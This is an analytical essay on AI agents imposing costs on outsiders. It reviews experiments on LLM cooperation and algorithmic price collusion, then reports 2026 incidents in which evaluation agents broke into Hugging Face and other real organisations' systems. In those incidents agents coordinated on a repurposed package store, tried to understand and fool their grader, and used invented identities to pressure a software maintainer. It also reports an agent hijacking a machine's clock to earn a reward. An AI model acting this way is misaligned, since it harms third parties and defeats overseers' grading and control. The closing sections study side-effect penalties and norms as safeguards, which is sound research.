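In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave each model 100 points, which it could keep or put all together into a pot that the experimenters doubled and shared equally. In a group of four, contributing 100 points returns only 50 to the contributor, but if everyone contributes, each ends up with 200. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, while its early reasoning model, o1, contributed 20 per cent of the time.

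GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than their reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within GPT-4o. When it had to work through five or six steps before choosing, it contributed about half as often. Asking it to reflect on its decision reduced its contributions by 58 per cent. The researchers also compared several models across six games. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish players who cheated. In repeated play, groups with more reasoning models earned less.

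In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), each agent chose, before contributing, between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another and a group without such sanctions. Punishing a free-rider helps everyone, but only the punisher pays for it, so a selfish agent would leave it to someone else. Some ordinary models reached and sustained high levels of cooperation, while others wavered, declined or stuck to a fixed strategy. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models cooperated poorly even though they had the means to enforce cooperation.

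These results are evidence against the hope that better reasoning alone will make agents more cooperative, but they are weaker evidence that capable agents would be selfish in practice. Economics textbooks explain why a selfish player should keep its money in this game, so a model that recognises the game may give the textbook answer. A model that reasons for longer has more chance to recognise it. The choice also has no real consequences, since the points buy nothing and the other players are programs. The percentages in the main comparison come from two 2024 models that their developers have since replaced.

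In Gauthier's terms, a player who keeps its points is only a free-rider, while the agent that overfishes the lake is a parasite. A model could refuse to contribute anything to a common pot and still leave other people's property alone.

### High prices without an agreement

In pricing experiments, agents cooperate with each other and customers pay higher prices as a result. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, put two agents based on GPT-4 in charge of prices for rival firms. Each agent's instructions were to pursue its own firm's long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion. The agents could not talk to each other. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw past prices and its own sales, read the notes it had written for itself and chose a new price.

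The experimenters had written the formula for customer demand, so they could calculate both the competitive price and the monopoly price. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Prices were lower, but still above that level, when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a rival usually sells more. In their notes, the agents mentioned wanting to avoid a price war, and further tests by Fish and colleagues indicated that this worry helped keep prices up.

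Earlier research found similar behaviour in pricing programs that learn by trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that those programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. But a firm can deploy a language model immediately with a page of instructions. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint Anthropic has already published for building shopping and merchant agents.

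*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents choosing how much of several products to sell divided the market between them. This reduces competition much as high prices do.

Suppose a product costs 1 to make. At a price of 1.50, two firms together sell 100 units and make a profit of 50. At 1.90, they sell 75 units and make 67.50. The firms gain 17.50, but the 75 remaining customers pay an extra 30 in total, and another 25 people go without a product they would have bought at the lower price. The customers' money is a means to the extra profit, because the profit comes from the higher price they pay. Nothing suggests that the agents wanted customers to be worse off.

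Whether this counts as an imposed cost depends on the baseline. The customers are worse off than under ordinary competition but better off than if neither firm sold anything. A principle that used only the second comparison would permit the high prices, so a designer who wants agents to compete has to make the competitive price the baseline.

A formula simulated the customers in these experiments, and nobody lost real money. But the instructions read like an ordinary business assignment, so the agents had less reason to treat the task as a textbook puzzle than players of the public goods game did. High prices were also the usual outcome, whereas the incidents of 2026 were rare events. The main uncertainty is how well the result applies to real markets, where firms use different models, see different data and face more than one rival.

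### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of security puzzles in which an agent must use one particular flaw to obtain a secret code. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous security work. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898.

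Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and a record of their messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of these agents helped attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

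Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes without solving the puzzles. But they apparently believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any code they had not obtained in the intended way. They hoped that material stored at Hugging Face would show them how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents were wrong about the grader and could have got full marks by submitting the codes they already had, which would mean that the search they imposed on Hugging Face was unnecessary.

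OpenAI gives a slightly different account, in which the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The two motives overlap. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main motive seemed to be understanding the grader for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. A language model made these classifications, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check them carefully.

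On either account, the agents broke into Hugging Face as a means to an end. OpenAI calls the agents' actions a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the evaluation, which is accurate if it means that the company did not intend them. But the agents targeted Hugging Face because they wanted its private data. Some of them had first asked for access to private datasets. A few of those requests succeeded, others went unanswered, and the next morning an agent found a way in. An agent that asks to rent a server and breaks in when the owner doesn't reply behaves in much the same way.

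The agents had little reason to think the attack was part of the test. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that it was, and one agent noted that the user had authorised it to attack only its assigned target. Some agents considered whether the attack was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. One admitted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

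However, one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for data, but consulted the message board first and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. These agents clearly knew the relevant norms, as GPT-4o did when Thorstad questioned it, but most agents in the attack gave the norms too little weight to stop. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

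The same agents treated each other generously. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help others. One agent urged another to go ahead with such a test, arguing that the information would "save hundreds". Others passed on their notes before their time ran out. This cooperation harmed Hugging Face. The agents shared tools and credentials, which made possible an attack that Wijk and colleagues doubt a single agent of similar ability could have carried out.

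Training had encouraged some of this conduct. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI later reviewed that training and found that cheating and probing off-limits systems had become more common as these behaviours earned rewards. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp but had no tool for doing so. It took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and received the reward.

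### Three companies that Anthropic's models broke into

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

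These agents had much better reason than OpenAI's to think that nothing was real. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and told them to find a secret on another machine. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment. The three models responded very differently when they saw signs that their targets were real.

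Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of these models, was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. When it had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company, and in four runs it obtained passwords or other private data. It eventually recognised in all four that the system was real, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

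Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, expecting a fictional company's computers to install it. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security firm. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the firm's network. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that everything was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

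The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the system was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

Opus 4.7 and the research model attacked the companies as a means of finding the secret. The security firm was at first a bystander, because Mythos 5 did not know it existed, but Mythos 5 then used the firm's credentials to get further.

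Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were following their instructions under a false belief. This describes the research model fairly but is generous to Opus 4.7, which continued after it no longer held that belief. Anthropic concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed. To get an account with the software library, the model tried and failed to obtain money for a phone number, then found another way to register.

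An agent can also have reason to stop without being certain that a target is real. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that publishing some software will affect real people, who would then lose 1,000 between them, so the expected loss to outsiders is 50. If winning the exercise is worth 10 to its principal, an agent that gave outsiders' losses even a quarter of the weight of its principal's gains would not publish the software. Once Mythos 5 had decided that a simulation was more likely, it treated the question as settled and never returned to it.

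Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not designed as a comparison. The models faced different tasks and found different evidence. The research model also went further than Anthropic would have wanted before it stopped.

### Fake identities in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, found a third group of cases on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a security challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

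In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI assistants, to run harmful programs.

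AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm in the real world. But the maintainer spent time examining a fraudulent contribution and dealing with people who did not exist, and a member of the public spent effort opening a suspicious file in a secure environment. These losses are small, but they fit the definition of an imposed cost.

According to AISI, deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task", and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The deception was again a means, because the plan could succeed only if the maintainer believed the lies. The agent showed no interest in hurting the maintainer as an end in itself. A purely spiteful agent, like the one in Clifton's analysis of conflict, could have caused trouble in other ways.

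It is less clear whether the agent thought the people were fictional. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, so it had not received the false assurance that Anthropic's models had. But it was working on a simulated network, and AISI describes the evidence as mixed. Its instructions did not forbid deceiving people or using the internet against them, because earlier models had not seemed to need such a warning.

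Some of the instructions were also faulty and led agents to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. Impossible tasks also played a large part in the Hugging Face attack, as 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from the set that no model had ever solved. An agent that can't reach its goal honestly has to choose between giving up and cheating, and persistence training makes giving up less likely. But impossibility is only part of the explanation, because in some of AISI's runs an agent attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

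### How common is this behaviour?

The rate depends enormously on which agents or runs we count. The following shares come from the numbers in the three organisations' cases.

| Agents or runs | Total | Acted against outsiders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in the July tests | tens of thousands | about 700 | about 3.5% at most |
| Of these, agents active on the message board as the attack grew | 533 | over 480 | over 90% |
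| Anthropic's runs under review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI's runs with Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI's runs with GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI's runs with five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic's figure is tiny partly because most runs probably never gave the model a chance to attack anyone real. A more useful figure would be how often a model breaks in once it finds a real system that would help it. For Opus 4.7, the only evidence is four runs of one test, and it carried on in all four. AISI's zero comes from too few runs to be very reassuring. If a model misbehaved in 6 per cent of runs, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance of seeing no cases in 44, and those 44 runs are spread over five models.

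The agents in these incidents also influenced one another, so we can't treat each agent's behavior as independent evidence of how such agents act. At Hugging Face, most agents joined an attack that others had already started and were recommending. If one persuasive agent recruits 500 others, we can learn a good deal from the 501 attacks about how readily these agents follow each other, but much less about how often one would start an attack alone. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort.

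Incidents reach the public only if somebody notices them and decides to report them. This could make agents look worse than they are, since nobody publishes an account of an agent that found a weak password and left it alone. It could also make them look better, because some incidents go unnoticed. AISI discovered its case because of unusual network traffic, and Anthropic found break-ins dating back to April only when it searched for them in July. An agent that used an idle server overnight would be even less likely to attract attention.

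All three organisations were testing agents' ability to hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to break into certain systems, but they also broke into systems that were off limits. That is worrying, but it doesn't show how often an agent would break into a server while preparing a weather simulation. The rate appears to depend heavily on such conditions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents attempting ExploitGym could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise off-limits systems when they worked with the instructions and software that its customers use.

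These cases also cannot show what the models would have done without any training in good conduct. The Claude models had been through their usual safety training, and neither OpenAI model was built simply to obey every request. This training did not reliably prevent attacks on outsiders, but the incidents do not show whether it made them rarer, or how much of the behaviour came from rewards for persistence. To separate these influences, a developer would have to test versions of one model that differed only in their safety training or in those rewards, giving each the same tasks with the same tempting but forbidden system within reach.

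## How could non-imposition be built into AI systems?

A developer who wants an agent to leave strangers' servers alone has to decide how much a stranger's loss should count against finishing the task. Freeman (2007), in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, a post to an early mailing list about superhuman AI, defended an answer that uses two numbers. His AI would multiply each person's gain by a "compassion" coefficient and each person's loss by a "respect" coefficient, then add up the results. If everyone has the same coefficients, *c* for compassion and *r* for respect, the AI tries to maximise

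*c* × total gains − *r* × total losses.

Another member of the list, Joshua Fox, asked why one coefficient was not enough. Freeman replied that an AI with equal coefficients would behave like Robin Hood, taking something from one person whenever someone else needed it slightly more. In the server example it would break in, since the principal's gain of 10 is more than the owner's loss of 6. It might also redistribute internal organs, and people who stood to lose would want to get rid of it. An AI with far more respect than compassion would hardly act, because nearly every action harms someone slightly. Freeman pointed out that his breathing used oxygen and added slightly to global warming. An AI with a similar metabolism and no compassion would probably kill itself to avoid this minor harm.

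He therefore wanted respect to outweigh compassion by a moderate factor, and guessed about 10. The break-in would then count as 10 − 60 = −50, so the AI would stay out. The factor also had to be low enough for the AI to stop violent crime, because stopping an attacker sets the attacker back. If an assault would set the victim back by 50 and benefit the attacker by 3, the AI would value stopping it at 50*c* − 3*r*, which is positive only if *r* is less than about 17 times *c*.

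Theft is a harder case for this arrangement. Suppose someone else's agent is about to break into the server, and stopping it would spare the owner a loss of 6 but deprive the intruder's principal of 10. With a ratio of 10, the AI would allow the theft, because 6 − (10 × 10) is negative. The formula counts losing the chance to steal as a harm like any other. Lester's theory exempts proportionate defence, and a designer who did the same could raise the respect coefficient without making the AI useless against crime.

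Any finite ratio also lets a large enough gain justify the break-in. Here, any gain above 60 is enough, and an AI that serves many people could easily reach that. If the simulation is worth 0.10 to each of 1,000 users, the total gain is 100, and the AI takes the server.

The blogger Peter (2007), in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, thought Freeman's work came close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power. But he complained that Freeman was adjusting parameters until the results matched present intuitions, for example by worrying about whether the AI would pay the grocer. Peter argued that if property rights serve people well, an AI could work this out by studying human behaviour. If it found something better than property, people should perhaps accept that, provided they had other ways to check that the AI was serving them.

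That condition is demanding, and Peter himself could not find a clear explanation of how the AI would infer what people want. A high respect coefficient gives some protection when the AI's estimates are wrong. An AI that underestimated the owner's loss as 2 would break in for any gain above 2 if its coefficients were equal, but would need a gain above 20 if their ratio were 10.

### Penalties for side effects

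Other researchers have looked for a safeguard that needs no estimate of anyone's welfare. At DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from an agent's reward when it changed its surroundings:

total reward = task reward − β × *d*(current state; baseline state).

Here *d* measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a robot to walk around a vase when crossing a room, but to break eggs when making an omelette. If walking around the vase lowers the robot's reward by 1 and making the omelette raises it by 50, a penalty of 5 for each broken object leads the robot to spare the vase and break the eggs.

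They tried three baselines in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the beginning | The agent stops changes that other people are making |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent ignores harm that skipping the action would also have caused |

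In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so agents that used the starting state as their baseline, with a sensitive measure of change, took the sushi off the belt. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase before it falls off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase counts as a lasting disturbance. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

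Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. An agent that has damaged a server should restore it, but the penalty can't distinguish repairing a harm from undoing a benefit, because both mean returning to the baseline. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset, because the agent is penalized for each change only once, at the time of the change. To catch delayed effects, such as placing a vase on a belt that will break it later, the agent also has to predict what would follow from each action if it then did nothing.

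The stepwise baseline still assumes that doing nothing is acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car with coffee in it along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Since a crash would spill the coffee anyway, the penalty doesn't discourage the agent from spilling it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they could not say how to define such a baseline for every task.

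Their measure of change, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to possible states of the world:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

In this formula, *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline and *x* runs through all *N* possible states. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 for every state the agent can ever reach.

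A room with two vases has four possible states, and all four are reachable while both vases are intact. If the agent breaks one vase, it can reach only two of them, so the relative reachability penalty is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for the first broken vase and adds nothing for the second. In a gridworld with a heavy box, agents that used the cruder measure pushed the box into a corner it couldn't be moved out of, under every baseline, while agents that used relative reachability took a longer route and left the box movable.

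But relative reachability counts possible states, not losses to people. In a room with ten vases, breaking the first removes half of the states that were reachable at the start, while breaking the tenth removes fewer than one in a thousand of them, though its owner may lose just as much. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. They also say that the exact measure is impractical outside gridworlds, because it requires computing how reachable every state is from every other.

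Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. The agent has a main reward *R* and a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do at that goal after taking action *a* in state *s*. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the agent maximises

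*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Breaking into the server would raise these scores to 13 and 11. The changes add up to 4, or 0.2 of the original total of 20. Multiplying 0.2 by λ, which Turner and colleagues set to 0.67 by default, gives a penalty of about 0.13. The agent therefore breaks in only if doing so adds more than 0.13 to its main reward.

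The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues expected that an agent able to pursue many unrelated goals would usually be able to pursue the one its designers should have given it. As few as five random goals prevented side effects in their gridworlds. An agent using the full method, with the stepwise baseline, passed all five of their tests. It didn't trap a crate, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, break a rescued vase or block a pallet that was already moving. An ordinary agent failed the first three. But if λ was above 1, the agent using the method never finished its task, because finishing ended its ability to pursue any auxiliary goal.

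The formula penalises increases in ability as well as decreases. If it penalised only decreases, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, because staying on lets it achieve more. Penalising increases also makes attainable utility preservation more relevant to theft than relative reachability is, because theft usually increases what the thief can do. Turner and others later found that the method, with a single auxiliary goal, also reduced side effects in SafeLife, a more complicated game.

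But the penalty does not depend on who owns the server. Renting it gives the agent about as much extra ability as breaking in, so the penalties are similar. If the agent instead deleted the owner's family photographs, its own abilities would barely change, and the penalty would be close to zero. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) argues more generally that these methods protect the agent's own options, while the people it affects may need quite different ones.

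*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with other scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent is working, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is better than guessing λ in advance, but the system can count an undesirable outcome only after someone recognises it, and the owner of an idle server, for example, may not notice one.

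### Agents that count other people's prospects

Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that side effects are really a proxy for negative externalities, and that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, took up this idea and made an agent's reward depend on what others could achieve after it had finished. When the agent completes its task, it receives

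α₁ × its own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(final state).

Each *V* is a guess about how well some other person or agent could do from that final state, and *P*(*V*) is the probability of that guess. As before, γ is the discount factor. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent values its own success and other people's prospects.

In the main test, two agents each had to make a box in a factory that opened with a single shared key. With α₁ set to 1 and both agents working at the same time, the outcome depended on α₂ as follows.

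| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | Considerate agent's reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 |

An agent with almost no concern for the other walks off with the key. It would lose 1 by returning the key and save the other agent 90, so it returns the key if it gives the other's interests more than 1/90 of the weight it gives its own. It would lose 8 by letting the other go first, and the other would gain 8, so it does that only if it gives the other's interests more weight than its own. Very little concern is therefore enough to prevent the worst behaviour in this world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne hoped that it might likewise be enough to prevent extinction.

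Concern for one person can also lead an agent to impose costs on another. In a second gridworld, the shortest path to the exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. An agent that gave the owner's loss a weight of 0 took the shortcut, and one that gave it a weight of 1 walked around. An agent with a weight of 10 spent 50 on a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too.

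This formula rewards an agent for helping people, so it is closer to benevolence than to non-imposition. Alamdari and colleagues also tried a version that replaces *V*(final state) with the smaller of *V*(final state) and *V*(initial state). The agent then loses reward if it leaves someone worse off than at the start, but gains nothing by leaving them better off. In a gridworld where several agents shared a doll, the agent using the original formula moved the doll closer to most of them. The agent using the modified formula left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one agent worse off.

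Even this version doesn't require consent. Alamdari and colleagues note that the agent may cause harm and then do just enough good to cancel it. An agent could use the server, leave the owner 6 worse off, and repair something else worth 6 to the same owner, and the loss under the formula would be zero.

The method also has practical limits. An agent that expects a penalty when it finishes may have a reason never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen if the agent loses some reward at every step and there is no discounting, but other cases remain open. They had no realistic way to obtain the guesses about other people's prospects, and they couldn't say how to compare one person's gains with another's, a problem Krakovna and Turner had tried to avoid. They also warned that someone could make the coefficient negative, which would produce an agent that tries to hurt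 people.

### Charging for harm

A government can make a polluter count the harm it causes, without changing what the polluter wants, by charging a tax equal to the damage. A company that cares only about profit will then pollute only when its gain exceeds the damage. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2024) applies this idea to AI agents.

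In their system, every agent reports how much it values each possible joint action, and a central mechanism picks the action *a*\* with the highest total. Agent *i* then pays

max over *a* of Σ *v*ⱼ(*a*) − Σ *v*ⱼ(*a*\*),

where both sums cover every agent except *i*. The first part is how well the others could have done if the mechanism had ignored agent *i*'s wishes, and the second is how well they actually do. The difference is the cost that agent *i*'s presence imposes on them.

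Suppose the weather agent values the server at 10 and the owner values it at 6. The mechanism gives the weather agent the server and charges it 6. The agent has no reason to lie, because its report affects whether it gets the server but not what it pays. If it reported 7, it would still pay 6, and if it reported 5, it would lose a server worth more to it than the charge. If it valued the server at 4, it would not get the server.

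However, the mechanism would then charge the owner 4 for keeping her own machine, because keeping it deprives the agent of something worth 4. The formula treats the server as though nobody owned it, much as Frederick's formula treated Alice's tree-house. Ng and colleagues noticed this problem in an example with a buyer and a seller. Under one of their remedies, nobody pays anything if there is no trade. But when there is a trade, the agent pays 6 and the owner receives 10, so someone else has to supply the missing 4. The formula therefore can't replace a decision about who owns what.

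Ng and colleagues illustrate the effect of a pollution charge with two oil refineries that earn $0.20 on each litre of fuel. If pollution is free, both run at full capacity. A charge of $190 per ton of greenhouse gas cuts their combined emissions by about 90 per cent. A regulator that doesn't know the right price can instead auction a fixed number of permits and let the refineries' bids determine it.

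The auction had a weakness similar to one in the pricing experiments. When the refineries bid what each batch of permits was worth to them, 15,000 permits sold for $11.2 million, or about $750 each. Learning agents that each pursued their own profit brought the average price down to $100. When they pursued their joint profit, it fell to zero, although they never communicated. The limit on pollution still held, because collusion could lower the price of the permits but not increase their number. A tax doesn't cap pollution, so an agent that finds a way to avoid paying it has no reason to limit its pollution.

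Outsiders also need someone to report their losses. The neighbour with the slow internet connection, for example, has no agent in the market, so the mechanism counts her loss as zero unless someone reports it for her.

### A price or a prohibition

A charge of 6 and a consent rule often lead to the same action. An agent that would gain 10 from using the server uses it under either rule, paying 6 under the charge or 7 in rent, and an agent that would gain only 4 doesn't use it under either. The rules differ when the gain is 6.5, because the agent would go ahead under the charge but the owner would refuse to rent for less than 7. They also differ if the owner won't rent at any price, since an agent that gains more than 6 would still use the server under the charge.

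A charge takes account of other people's losses, but under the non-imposition principle, people also have a say in whether they bear them. Charges suit harms that are small, common and easy to measure, such as a little extra traffic on a shared network, where asking thousands of people for permission would be a greater burden than the harm itself. They are less suitable for harms such as the loss of a server or a kidney.

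Designers can express a prohibition as a constraint. The agent first discards every plan that would impose an unpermitted cost, then picks the best of those that remain. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* contrasts this order with earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, whose agent puts its assigned task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can without lowering task performance by more than a fixed allowance. In the server example, suppose the allowance is 2. Renting would leave the principal with 3 instead of 10, a loss of 7 that exceeds the allowance, so that agent breaks in. An agent that applies the constraint first rules out breaking in, so it rents.

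A penalty can be as effective as a prohibition if it exceeds anything the agent could gain by breaking the rule. If the agent could never gain more than 10 from a break-in, a penalty of 11 will prevent all break-ins. But a developer has to know that upper limit in advance, and there may be no limit to what Omohundro's chess robot could gain, because it can always use more resources.

A strict constraint faces a new form of Freeman's problem, because an agent that tolerated no risk to anyone could do nothing. The designer therefore has to set a threshold, for example by allowing only plans whose expected cost to each outsider is below 0.01. But unless the threshold applies to all copies of the agent together, a million copies could impose a total expected cost of nearly 10,000 on one person without any of them breaking the rule.

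### Norms in company documents

None of these formulas governs the language-model agents people use today. Their developers describe good conduct in long documents and train the models to follow them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for harm that it would itself cause, and limits how far Claude should step in to prevent other harm that it hasn't been asked to address. This distinction is close to the one between non-imposition and benevolence.

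For most cases, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh considerations such as how severe and reversible a harm is and whether the people affected have consented. It reserves absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme acts, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Consent to the use of a server is therefore one consideration among several. The constitution also advises Claude to be slow to conclude, during a difficult task, that a situation isn't real. Mythos 5 drew that conclusion before it published its malicious software.

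OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that an agent should work within a scope it has agreed with its user, including which side effects are acceptable. The agent should control harmful side effects and tell the user about them. It should not pursue computing power, credentials or other resources as ends in themselves. This last rule is aimed at the behaviour Omohundro predicted, but an agent could also steal a server as a means to complete a task the user requested. The agreement about scope doesn't settle that case fairly, because the server's owner isn't a party to it.

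Recent tests give some idea of how well such instructions work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. An agent could complete a task while also doing something nobody had authorised, such as changing the wrong record or writing to the wrong person. Such violations occurred in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs. The worst model's violation rate was 4.7 times the best model's, although the models completed the tasks about equally well, so a developer can't judge an agent's restraint from its success.

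The rate was 38.8 per cent when the instructions were ambiguous, compared with about 8 per cent for the other kinds of trap. An agent that isn't sure which of two people called Anna should get a confidential file can ask, but agents seem to need separate training to do so. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained models learned to ask in unfamiliar tasks with ambiguous contacts. An agent needs this skill to follow a consent rule, because if it never asks, it can only hold back or act without permission. The paper adds that researchers have mostly used side effects to evaluate language-model agents and have done less to train agents to avoid them.

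Many failures come from overlooking the harm. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking, using tasks where they could discover the danger only from what appeared on screen. For example, one page might show that a server is running someone's backup, while a button on the next page restarts the server. Without step-by-step reasoning, general-purpose models carried out the harmful action in 71 to 92 per cent of these tasks. With reasoning, they did so in 18 to 52 per cent, which fell to between 1 and 22 per cent when the user's instructions included one sentence describing the danger.

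The pages stayed the same, so the models evidently knew that the action was wrong once someone pointed out what it would do. In the public goods experiments, by contrast, reasoning made models contribute less. Reasoning can help an agent notice a victim, but also what the agent itself would gain. Two models built specifically to operate computers did little better when the danger was in the instructions, causing the harm in 72 and 51 per cent of tasks.

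An agent that notices a victim may still be unwilling to give up anything to spare them. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests this by having an agent drive machinery through fields with animals in its way. The instructions never mention the animals, and going around them uses extra fuel. The benchmark separates a model's statements about animals from the extra fuel it uses to avoid killing them. A similar test could measure how much money an agent would give up to rent a server rather than break into one.

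### Learning what is appropriate locally

A written document can't list every cost that people allow each other to impose. One laboratory lets students use any idle machine at night, while a hospital forbids it. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that people rarely handle such differences by calculating what is best. Someone in an unfamiliar setting instead asks, roughly, what a person like them does in a situation like this, and completes the pattern from experience. In their account, conduct is appropriate in a community if it fits conventions that members uphold by approving or disapproving of each other's behaviour.

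Language models also work by completing patterns, so Leibo and colleagues think they could learn many local norms in the same way. Such an agent might use the laboratory's machines freely and leave the hospital's alone, without a theory explaining both. This would help with the list of permitted costs, much of which comes from custom. It is also a partial answer to Peter, who thought an AI could infer property rights by watching people. An agent that learned norms this way would follow them because they are the local custom, even if it thought it had found something better.

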